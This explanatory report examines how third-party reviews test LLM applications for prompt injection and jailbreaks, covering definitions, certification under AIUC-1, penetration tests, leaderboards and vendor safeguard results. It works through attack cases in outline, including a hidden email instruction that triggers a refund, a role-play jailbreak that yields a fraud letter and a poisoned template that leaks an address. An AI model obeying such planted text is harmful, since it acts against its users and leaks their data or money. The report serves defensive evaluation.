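# Prompt injection and jailbreak resistance in third-party reviews of language-model applications: what is measured and what the tests miss

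## Prompt injection and jailbreaks: definitions and the difference

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks on software built on large language models, the systems that read a text and write its continuation. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where the model will read them, and the model follows them instead of instructions from the people who built or use the product. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce content or help that its rules forbid. Both attacks use ordinary language, so the attacker only needs to get text to the model and doesn't need a stolen password or a bug in the program's code.

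Assessors, who are people or organizations outside the companies that develop and deploy a product, often report on both attacks. The application they review is a deployed product built on a language model, including its instructions, data sources, tools and filters. An application is also an agent if its model can take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code.

### One text from three sources

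Each time the model responds, the application first assembles a single text for it to read. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, write this text as a context ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt, s, holds the application developer's standing instructions, which users normally don't see. The user's message is u. Everything else is data, d: retrieved documents, web pages, emails, tool-call results, and notes the application has kept from earlier sessions. A well-behaved model should follow the instructions in s and u, and use d only as information, without obeying any instructions it contains.

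Suppose a shop runs a support assistant that answers customers, reads incoming email and can issue refunds of up to 200 euros. Its s contains the rules for when a return qualifies for a refund and a list of subjects to avoid. Its u is a customer's question in the chat window or a staff member's request. Its d contains order records and the contents of the inbox. The shop's payment software rejects any refund above 200 euros, regardless of the model's output. But the rules for who qualifies for a refund are written only in s, which is text like u and d.

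Developers mark the boundaries with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking. System prompts take priority over user messages, and the model may use tool outputs as information but should not follow instructions in them. But the model receives all of this, including the tags, as one continuous stream of tokens (words and fragments of words), and has to learn from training what the tags mean.

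To test how well models learn to distinguish roles, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the tag. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could only learn from the tag's effect on the activations. They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The probe identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the figure was still 85%, and the probe gave only 2% to "user", the true label, so the style of the text had outweighed the tag. Style also outweighed the tag when they put text in a user's style inside tool tags, which one model represented as user text with a probability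 of 87.6%.

This confusion seems to affect whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Probes need access to a model's internals, so this evidence comes from open models. It also doesn't show that models obey whatever they read. They often ignore planted commands, but they lack a boundary that holds however the attacker words the text.

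### Who attacks, who is harmed, whose rule breaks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, a bad actor makes the system act against the intent of its user. Jailbreaks usually seek content that endangers the public, whereas injections tend to harm particular people, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files.

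Prompt injection also has a direct form, in which the attacker is the user. According to TAIRC's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, the US standards body NIST distinguishes direct from indirect injection by the channel used. Direct injection comes through the normal user interface, while indirect injection is placed in material that the application later retrieves or processes.

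| | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | The user | Someone else, who writes content the model will read |
| Where the text enters | u | u | Usually d |
| Whose rule breaks | Mainly the model developer's rules on content | The application developer's instructions in s | The instructions in s, u or both |
| Who is usually harmed | Third parties | The business that runs the application | The user, the business, or people whose data it holds |

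A jailbreak and a direct injection can look identical in the chat window, and one message can be both. They differ in which instructions they override. A jailbreak defeats rules that mostly come with the model, so it may well work on the same model outside the application. A direct injection requires an application that has given the model its own instructions, because those are what it overrides.

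A customer might jailbreak the support assistant by setting up a role-play and, inside the story, asking for a fraud letter in a bank's name. The model would refuse the plain request, but it writes the letter as part of the fiction. The harm falls on whoever receives the letter. The shop loses no money, though it would be embarrassed if a newspaper published the transcript.

In an example of indirect injection, a stranger emails the shop's support address. The email looks like an ordinary complaint about a late parcel, but it also contains text, formatted so that people won't notice it, that tells the assistant to pay the stranger 180 euros. A member of staff asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The model reads the email as part of d, treats the hidden text as an instruction and calls the refund tool. The payment software allows the refund because it is below the cap. The member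 of staff, who is the user here, did nothing wrong and may see only the summary.

"Treat d as inert" is harder to apply in a support inbox than in theory, because customers' emails legitimately ask for things. If a customer wants her money back because her kettle arrived broken, the assistant should apply the refund policy in s to the facts in her email. The email becomes an injection when its text replaces the policy.

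### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a customer talks the assistant into a refund she isn't owed. If she falsely claims that her parcel never came, and the policy covers lost parcels, the model followed its instructions on false facts. This is ordinary fraud, which might have fooled a human clerk too. If she poses as a manager and persuades the model that the policy no longer applies, her words have displaced s, which makes it a direct prompt injection. The wording of Nasr and colleagues doesn't clearly cover her. She is the user, so nobody defeated the user's intent, and the rule she broke was the shop's, not the model designer's.

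A broader definition easily covers her case. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) paraphrases the August 2026 edition's definition as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application developer did not intend. Read loosely, this might even cover the lie about the parcel, since no shop intends to pay people who lie to it.

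An early version of *LLM01*, OWASP's entry on prompt injection, gave as an example a user who gets the assistant to print its system prompt. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), the 2025 edition gave system prompt leakage its own entry, which the 2026 edition widened and renamed "hidden context exposure". "Direct prompt injection" describes how the user got the text out, if he did it by overriding the system prompt, while "hidden context exposure" describes what got out. Two assessors could therefore file the same transcript under different headings and both be right. Whether the leak matters depends on what the system prompt contained. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* repeats OWASP's advice to assume that outsiders can discover system prompts and to keep passwords and other secrets out of them.

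The hardest case to classify is a user who pastes in a poisoned document. Suppose a customer copies a template complaint letter from a website into the chat, and the website's owner has planted lines in it that tell any AI model to disclose the customer's home address. The injection is direct by channel, because the text arrives in u, but indirect by author, because someone other than the user wrote the instruction and the user is the victim. We count it as indirect here because authorship better identifies who attacked whom. But a defence based on channel will treat the text as a message from a trusted user. Damianakis and Psounis report Anthropic's finding that training to recognise injections in tool results left early snapshots of a model *more* likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A test that hides its attacks only in tool results would miss that weakness.

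Defenders can also plant text to disrupt an AI agent. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* describes how the security firm Tracebit hid short passages on sensitive subjects among decoy credentials in a simulated corporate network, to trigger refusals in any AI agent that broke in. Over 152 runs with five models, agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of runs without the planted text and 15% of runs with it.

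### One label, several tests

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). He calls an attack prompt injection only if the application joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt from its developer, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety filters.

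OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, by contrast, calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection. So does MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Pillar also complains that product pages in its own industry promise "prompt injection protection" without stating which attacks they cover. Pillar sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but the complaint is easy to believe. Ye and colleagues take a middle position, counting a chat jailbreak as prompt injection only if the user's text impersonates a more privileged role. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* credits a public exchange between Willison and other researchers with changing its author's mind about the definitions.

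None of these usages is exactly wrong, but they make headline results easy to misread. A review of the support assistant might report a 2% success rate for prompt injection when the testers typed every attack into the chat window. That figure would describe how the assistant handles hostile customers, and the inbox would remain untested. The press made a similar mistake when it called the user-typed attacks in a Cisco study prompt injection. TAIRC points out that a model may resist an attack in a text-only interface but fail once an application gives it retrieved documents. Readers therefore need to check who wrote the attack text, whether it entered through u or d, and what the attacker was trying to get.

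### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on the databases behind websites. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A vulnerable website pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program fixes the command in advance, with gaps for the values, and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

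The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the analogy between prompt injection and SQL injection misleading. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, its Technical Director for Platforms Research, David C, argued that prompt injection may never have a cure like the one for SQL injection. That cure can enforce the difference between commands and values because a database handles them differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and has no inherent distinction between instructions and data to enforce. In his account, training models to give priority to instructions, marking off the data and scanning for attacks all try to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it.

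He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. If the confusion can't be eliminated, the designer has to limit the damage with ordinary code that constrains the system's actions. He endorses a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The shop's assistant would then lose access to the refund tool while reading mail from strangers. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a business that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

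The post argues from how models work and reports no experiment. The probe results of Ye and colleagues give it some support, and OWASP's 2026 edition takes a very similar position, advising developers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. The weakest step in the argument is from "no inherent distinction" to "never", because the first phrase describes today's models and someone could build a model differently.

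*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined the separation between instructions and data and offered a way to estimate it without access to a model's internals. *ASIDE* (2025), which aims to build this separation into the model's architecture, uses a test of this kind with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. *ASIDE* also measures how well the model still does its ordinary work, because a model could avoid injection by ignoring everything.

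A high score on that test would be only weak evidence against the NCSC's argument, because nobody wrote the stray instructions to beat the model being tested. In a study by Nasr and colleagues, two defences that rely on prompting, one of which marks off trusted text with special delimiters, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's ready-made attacks but more than 95% of attacks adapted to the defences. Stronger evidence against the argument would be a model that keeps ignoring instructions in d when capable attackers tailor their text to it, and still does useful work. In such a model, probes should classify text in a user's style inside tool tags as tool output. Even this would fall short of a parameterised query's guarantee, which covers every possible input, because it would show only that the attacks tried had failed.

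There is also reason to doubt that the guarantee can carry over. A parameterised query works because the visitor's text doesn't need to change what the command does, whereas the support assistant reads a customer's email so that the contents can change what it does next. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Help Net Security quotes, says that, in general, once a system puts untrusted data into a model's input, that data influences the output. A shop could stop an email's contents from directly triggering a refund, for instance by letting the model only sort emails into fixed categories and leaving every refund to conventional code or a person. That would protect the money much as a parameterised query protects a database, but the assistant could no longer settle a complaint on its own.

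## Third-party review: who tests deployed applications and what they issue

A third-party review is a test or audit of an AI product by an assessor who neither built the model nor runs the product. For the shop's support assistant, that rules out the company that trained the model, the shop and any software firm that sold the shop the assistant. The assessor issues a result, usually a certificate, a list of flaws or a score, that others can use to decide whether to trust the product.

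A system card is a developer's own report on a model, including the results of its safety tests. It may include parts of a third-party review, but it is not one itself. Developers sometimes bring in outsiders, and the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, distinguishes two kinds of assessment they can do. In confirmatory assessments, outsiders check how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions hold up. In robustness assessments, they apply their own methods, which is more informative because a developer can run its tests carefully and still leave out an important attack. Under the Forum's scheme, developers also choose when to bring in outsiders and how deep the assessments go. A system card also describes the model without the rest of the deployed application, such as a shop's instructions, inbox and refund tool.

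A security vendor's sales test can be hard to tell apart from a third-party review. A company that sells filters attacks a prospective customer's chatbot, shows the failures and quotes a price for the filter. The failures may be real, but the vendor chose the attacks, and it earns more if many succeed before the purchase and few succeed afterwards. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the tester would have earned as much if the chatbot had resisted the attacks.

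### Who pays and who may read the result

Most outside testing takes one of four forms.

| | Certification | Commissioned penetration test | Public leaderboard | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company that sells the application | The company that sells or runs the application, sometimes a buyer | The organization that runs the leaderboard, or its sponsors | Taxpayers |
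| What the assessor issues | A certificate, with an audit report behind it | A list of flaws, often with a short letter confirming the test | Scores for many models | A report to the developer, sometimes with a public version |
| Who may read it | Anyone can see the certificate; buyers usually have to ask for the report | The client; customers often see only the letter or a summary | Anyone, though the attacks may stay private | The developer and the government; the public sees what they release |

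In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, within limits that both sides agree beforehand. The product's seller usually commissions the test, but KoreLogic, a security firm, also offers to test AI products that a client is thinking of buying. A buyer who pays for the test has no reason to want a flattering report, but the testers need the seller's cooperation to see more than an ordinary customer would.

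Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute mainly test powerful models and their safeguards, using access that the developers grant. They are unlikely to test an ordinary application such as a refund assistant. For these applications, governments have tended to write guidance and bring deployers together with private testers, as Singapore has done.

### AIUC-1: what the certificate requires

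AIUC-1 is a private certification standard for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. According to Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it aims to be a "SOC 2 for AI agents". Business customers often request a SOC 2 report, an audit of a supplier's general security controls, before they buy software. The SOC 2 report doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection.

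AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, filed with the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), reproduces the standard's release of 15 July 2026. The release lists 51 active requirements under six headings, from data and privacy to society. B001, "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness", bears most directly on prompt injection and jailbreaks. It requires the vendor to run a testing programme "to validate system resilience against adversarial inputs and prompt injection attempts", organised around a taxonomy of threats.

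Beneath each requirement, AIUC lists things a vendor should do and things it may do. Under B001 the vendor should:

- draw up a taxonomy of attacks that fits the system and its uses;
- carry out adversarial testing at least quarterly;
- keep secure records of the test cases, methods and outcomes;
- give each fix an owner and a deadline, according to its severity.

AIUC's examples of testing include red teaming, prompt injection, jailbreaking and simulated malicious tool calls. But the wording doesn't distinguish direct from indirect injection, so a tester could plausibly satisfy it without testing injection through the inbox. Another requirement, D004, narrows this gap by calling for outside experts to test tool calls, including those that carry out unauthorised actions, at least every three months. AIUC suggests using the 2023 edition of a NIST classification of attacks as the taxonomy,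 though its own filing cites the 2025 edition.

The text is also a little unclear about who may do the testing. The title of B001 specifies a third party, but the body doesn't repeat the condition. By contrast, under D004 and the requirements on harmful outputs and hallucinations, the vendor must appoint outside experts and keep records of their qualifications and independence. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a paraphrase of the January 2026 release, assigns the B001 testing to "qualified third parties" as well.

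Under AIUC's current certification model, auditors accredited by AIUC assess the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts the test set at more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, updated quarterly. The auditors don't run these tests, though their marketing might suggest that they do. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, advertises "credible, independent evidence" from adversarial testing and audit combined, but BSI itself performs only the operational controls audit, which covers governance, policies and processes.

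B001 and the controls beneath it set no maximum share of successful attacks, no minimum number of attempts and no definition of success. As worded, they require a vendor only to test, record the results and follow up on them. AIUC keeps more detailed evidence items in an online registry, which it treats as the authoritative version, and it could apply its own thresholds before issuing a certificate. A buyer should therefore ask which threshold, if any, AIUC applied to the agent.

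There is a decent argument for leaving the attack success rate off a certificate, since a 2% rate might be tolerable for an assistant that recommends products but not for one that moves money. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) makes the same point about errors in general, noting that people will accept fewer of them from a clinical application than from a customer service chatbot. In its filing, AIUC recommends that a bank record the acceptance criteria for each deployment and decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The drawback is that two certified agents can differ a great deal in how easily an attacker hijacks them, and a buyer cannot use the certificate to rank them.

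AIUC certifies a specific agentic system, not a company or everything it sells. In its filing, AIUC says the boundary of such a system may include model versions, system prompts, data sources, memory, tools, permissions and points where a human approves an action. It also concedes that certificates held by a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a customer has configured and controlled a particular use properly. Suppose a shop buys a certified assistant, connects it to its inbox and lets it pay refunds. If the certified configuration had no inbox, AIUC never tested whether a stranger could manipulate the assistant by email.

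AIUC illustrates its approach with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show the auditor how it restricts the agent's tools, what transaction limits apply and what its logs record, and might add human approval for sensitive actions. An outside tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Combining the two is sensible because testing can reveal a missing limit, and once the limit is in place it still protects the money if a later attack succeeds against the model.

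The testing schedule is a weaker point. B001 requires outside testing every quarter, rather than whenever the product changes. Under other requirements, a vendor has to define which changes need approval, such as a new model or altered guardrails, and test them internally before deployment. But as the requirements are worded, a vendor that replaced its model the day after a quarterly test could run the new one for almost three months before an outside tester attacked it. In the same filing, AIUC advises financial regulators to link reassessment to such changes.

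### Zeltser's questions about who runs it

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to treat the report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. He has doubts about the scope, the choice of auditor and AIUC's incentives.

Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data to include. AIUC has since proposed a definition, but for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, and it has a scoping method for its own audits. Neither stops a vendor from submitting its best-defended product. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the report covers. He warns that a phrase as vague as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses.

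The vendor also chooses its auditor. Auditing firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Separate accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers for ISO 42001, an international standard on how organizations manage AI, but AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. BSI lists three accreditations on its AIUC-1 page, all for ISO 42001.

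Zeltser considers the incentives the most consequential problem. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality standards, also warns that a single small company drives the standard for commercial purposes.

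According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders reply that insuring the agents it certifies gives AIUC a reason to test hard, because it loses money when they fail. This is a good argument, and the rating agencies had no equivalent incentive, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself bears. If another insurer covered most of it, lax testing would look fine until claims arrived, and AIUC would suffer only later, when that insurer raised its prices or stopped providing coverage.

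The order of the work creates another conflict. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the vendor close gaps in its policies and technical defences, then runs the adversarial tests, and the audit comes last. Vendors probably find this helpful, and the agent may well end up safer, but a tester who has just advised on the defences has some stake in seeing them hold and may share the vendor's blind spots. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, stresses that it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. That keeps the audit separate from the advice, but AIUC still both advises the vendor and runs the attacks. Sensiba, another firm offering the audit, tells clients that they will work with their auditor throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps.

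AIUC's filing to the Financial Stability Board seems to address some of Zeltser's points, though it isn't a reply. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1, since one company tests every agent that holds the certificate. If that company's scenarios omit a type of attack, every certified agent could be vulnerable to it.

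The standard's text largely supports Zeltser's advice to buyers. He tells them to request evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also tells them to examine the testing behind the safety and society requirements, which he thinks vendors can meet with documentation alone. He is right about society, because vendors can "implement or document guardrails" to meet the two requirements on cyber attacks and weapons, which cover some of the most serious things a jailbreak could extract. His criticism fits the safety requirements less well, since three of them call for quarterly testing by outside experts.

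### Penetration tests: a list of flaws, not a rate

Penetration testers often use OWASP's ranked list of risks as a checklist. Besides prompt injection, the 2025 edition includes disclosure of sensitive information, failure to check the model's output before another program uses it, and "excessive agency", which means giving the model more tools or permissions than its job needs. In a test of the shop's assistant, the testers would send it crafted emails, try to read another customer's orders, check whether its replies could carry harmful code into a staff member's browser, and try to make the refund tool exceed its limits. They might also attempt jailbreaks, which OWASP classifies under prompt injection.

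A useful test also targets the ordinary software around the model. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends sending crafted tool calls directly to the layer that controls access, without involving the model. If that layer accepts a 5,000-euro refund, the shop has a serious flaw, even when the assistant refuses to request one. OWASP also asks testers to define their minimum coverage in advance, including which layers they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks. They should then report every category of threat they didn't test, because OWASP counts a gap in coverage as a finding.

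KoreLogic offers to test a similar mixture of things in agents, including whether the agent can escape its restricted environment, how safely it uses tools, and whether investigators can trace an action to its origin. An attack success rate would measure very little of this.

Suppose the testers send the shop's assistant 40 emails containing planted instructions, and three trigger a refund. An assessor who measures rates would report a 7.5% success rate. A penetration tester would report a single finding, that text in an incoming email can trigger a payment, with a severity grade, steps to reproduce it and advice on fixing it. If the first email had worked, the tester might have stopped there and moved on to the order records. The report would be just as alarming, but readers couldn't calculate a success rate from it.

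From the finding, the shop learns what to repair and how much damage to expect, but not how often an attacker would succeed. The rate gives some idea of frequency, but it counts a 20-euro refund and a leak of every customer's address as one success each unless the assessor weights them. A short list of findings is also weak evidence of security on its own, because two specialists with three days and no access to the inbox will find less than five with a month and full access.

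A "closed" finding means less for a prompt injection than for a coding error, unless the shop has changed what the model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve each refund. If the payment software wrongly accepts refunds above 200 euros, a programmer can correct the check, and the testers can confirm that it now rejects them. If a planted email can trigger a refund, the shop might add a filter that catches the testers' email. A retest with the same email would then close the finding, but a differently worded email might still get through.

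Customers seldom see the findings. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for Qualified, an AI sales product, attests that a test took place and describes its scope, but omits the vulnerabilities by design. Salesforce refers customers to its SOC 2 report for an outside view of how it handles vulnerabilities. Withholding the findings is sensible because a detailed list of open flaws would help attackers, but a customer with only the attestation can't tell whether the test found serious problems.

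### October Health: when a new test doesn't renew an old one

October's *Independent Penetration Testing* describes such a test publicly without claiming too much. October Health has an accredited outside provider assess its AI systems, Luna, Ash and Ivy, every year. The tests cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, attempts to extract the system's instructions, and ways for one user to reach another's data. Each finding gets an owner, a severity, a target date and evidence of closure. Customers can request the available material through October's Trust Centre.

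October also ran an automated evaluation of its models in September, and it states that this evaluation "does not renew" the outside assessment. It adds that repeating the automated tests is not a new penetration test and does not validate the security of its current gateway, the software between users and the models. This is correct, but companies are tempted to blur the distinction because the newer date looks better. An automated evaluation sends the model a set of inputs and scores the replies. If a programming mistake in the gateway let users read each other's conversations, the score could stay the same, and only someone attacking the whole application would be likely to notice the mistake.

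October does not publish the assessor's name, the test date or the findings, and refers readers to the assessment report for the date. Readers can learn from the page that an outside test takes place every year and what it covers, but not how recent the latest one is or whether a severe flaw remains open. A customer who requests the report can presumably find out, so the page is more useful as a guide to what to request than as evidence of security.

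### What national guides ask of an assessor

Singapore has probably done the most to make application testing routine. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The guidelines draw on feedback from more than 60 companies in a public consultation, input from government security specialists, and a pilot that matched 17 companies deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation, which launched the pilot with IMDA, said that most AI testing still focused on the safety of the underlying models, even though connecting a model to a company's data and systems creates more places for it to fail.

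AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the kit's four risks as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, so a tester who follows the kit has to examine security as well as reliability. The kit offers guidance on methods and on choosing meaningful tests, and accompanying software runs some of the tests automatically. In the walkthrough in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user connects an application, selects the data disclosure test, chooses how many prompts to send and supplies access to a second model, GPT-4o, which judges the replies. The software converts the score into a grade from A to E.

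The shop could run that procedure on its own assistant in an afternoon and choose the number of prompts itself. A grade becomes part of a third-party review only when an independent assessor runs the test and reports the settings. Even then, an A for data disclosure comes from one set of prompts and one judge, and wouldn't show that the assistant ignores instructions planted in its inbox.

Published reports on named products are still unusual, but Singapore's programmes have produced two. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the testing firm's work with IMDA and Singapore Airlines on the airline's search assistant. The partners wanted to share a method that testers of similar assistants could reuse, and they mainly tested performance, not security. AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) is more relevant to security. The testing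 firm Advai identified the risks that mattered for its client's use of CheckMate, a product that accepts text, images and captioned images. It combined benchmarks, unfamiliar data and synthetic samples with malicious inputs, and used several measures of robustness instead of a single rate.

Other guides treat attacks as one item among many. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Test for safety, robustness, and reliability* requires Australian government agencies to do some testing, including tests with incorrect or harmful inputs. Agencies "should" also do adversarial testing, in which someone tries to break the security and privacy measures, but this is not compulsory, so an agency could meet every requirement without anyone having seriously tried to hijack its system.

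The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* is written for auditors, who mostly examine other people's evidence. Under these guidelines, auditors look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists and confirm that the application's controls are independently audited at least every 12 months. The guidelines also call for assessments after significant changes, which B001's schedule does not include. But a record of a penetration test shows only that a test happened. To judge the test's quality, the auditor would need its scope, methods and findings.

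### Who benefits from the score

Nearly every assessor in this market has some interest in the result. A firm that performs penetration tests wants its client to return next year, so it has a reason to be lenient. AIUC wants vendors to seek certificates. A government institute has no customers, but it depends on developers for early access to their models and may be reluctant to annoy them. An assessor that sells defences, by contrast, has a reason to make undefended products look weak.

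Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how the second pressure can arise even when results are public. Gray Swan, which sells protection for AI systems, writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and says it publishes every result. By December 2026 the tracker held reports on 78 models, all free to read, and its 17 benchmarks included one for indirect prompt injection. Most rows concern models, so they describe the model inside an application like the shop's rather than the finished product.

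Gray Swan publishes an independence policy alongside the tracker. If the company pays for all the testing itself, no developer can buy a better score or threaten to stop paying after a bad one, which removes a serious conflict of interest. Gray Swan still has an interest in the market for protection, because each poor score for an unprotected model gives the developers and deployers who read the tracker a reason to buy a defence, and they are potential customers.

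The conflict is sharpest where Gray Swan tests its own product. In December 2026 it added prompt injection results for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL running with Gray Swan's Cygnet, and it labelled the entry openly. But Gray Swan also wrote the test, and it keeps the test items private so that they don't leak into developers' training data. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether Cygnet has an advantage. Cygnet could have one without any cheating, because the engineers who collect attacks for the benchmark and those who build the defence may have learned from the same attacks.

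FAR.AI, a research non-profit, runs its own leaderboard, and agreement between the two leaderboards on the same model and type of attack would be some reassurance. A stronger check on Cygnet would be for an assessor with no connection to Gray Swan to test the protected model with attacks Gray Swan has never seen, and to publish the result even if it was unfavourable.

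## The system under test: model, safeguards and application

The system under test is the exact combination that an assessor attacks. It includes the model version and its settings, the tools and data the model can reach, and the harness, which is the software that runs the model, passes it content and carries out its tool calls. It also includes any safeguards added around the model, such as input filters, output filters and approval steps. For example, Gray Swan tested Nemotron 3.5 Super VL running with Cygnet, so the score applies to the model and the defence together, and a test of Nemotron alone could have produced a very different result.

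Suppose a review finds that 2% of planted emails got the shop's support assistant to pay a refund. To use or repeat that result, a reader needs to know at least seven things about the assistant. Changing any one of them changes what the test measures.

| What to record | A change at the shop | Why the 2% may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The shop moves to the model's next release | The new model may be easier or harder to hijack |
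| Reasoning setting | The shop turns off step-by-step reasoning to get faster replies | The model now acts on an email without first working through it |
| System prompt | The shop adds "settle routine complaints without asking staff" | The assistant has new grounds for paying whoever writes in |
| Tools | The shop adds a tool that changes delivery addresses | An attacker can now divert parcels, which nobody tested |
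| Filters | Staff switch off an email filter that kept blocking genuine complaints | The test included a defence that has gone |
| Harness | The shop moves the same model and prompt to another firm's agent software | Emails reach the model in a different form, and its tool calls pass different checks |
| Date | The shop changes nothing, but the model's provider updates the service | The tested system may no longer exist |

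Reviewers can easily overlook the reasoning setting, and its effect is hard to predict. Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4.8 model with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In coding tasks, thinking cut the share of injection attempts that succeeded from 17.44% to 7.03%. In browser tasks, it raised the share from 17.8% to 31.5%. A reviewer who tested only one setting in one of these environments could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

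### Claude Opus 5 in the browser

In July 2026, Anthropic published two very different results for a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on the same browser tasks. The test used 129 simulated environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers. Anthropic chose environments where the model was certain to see the attack, either in a screenshot or in the page text. The attacker had 10 attempts at each scenario, and a program in the environment checked whether the injection had worked.

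Every test ran in the harness of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser. Anthropic first removed the product's safeguards and then switched on "auto mode", its strongest set. With thinking on, the results were:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken at least once, auto mode |
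|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

Auto mode has two parts. Probes inspect what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. A classifier checks the model's outgoing tool calls and blocks those it labels dangerous. In the shop, a probe would inspect the stranger's email and the classifier would check the refund request.

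Anthropic describes the two layers as failing independently, because one examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions. The design is sensible, but both layers could still miss the same attack. For example, a polite complaint that leads to an ordinary refund of 180 euros might look harmless at both points.

The absence of successful attacks is impressive, particularly for Mythos 5, which attackers hijacked in more than half the scenarios when it had no safeguards. But a true success rate above zero can still produce no successes in 1,290 attempts. It is also unclear whether the red-teamers revised their attacks against auto mode or only against the unprotected model. Revising them against auto mode would be a harder test of the safeguards.

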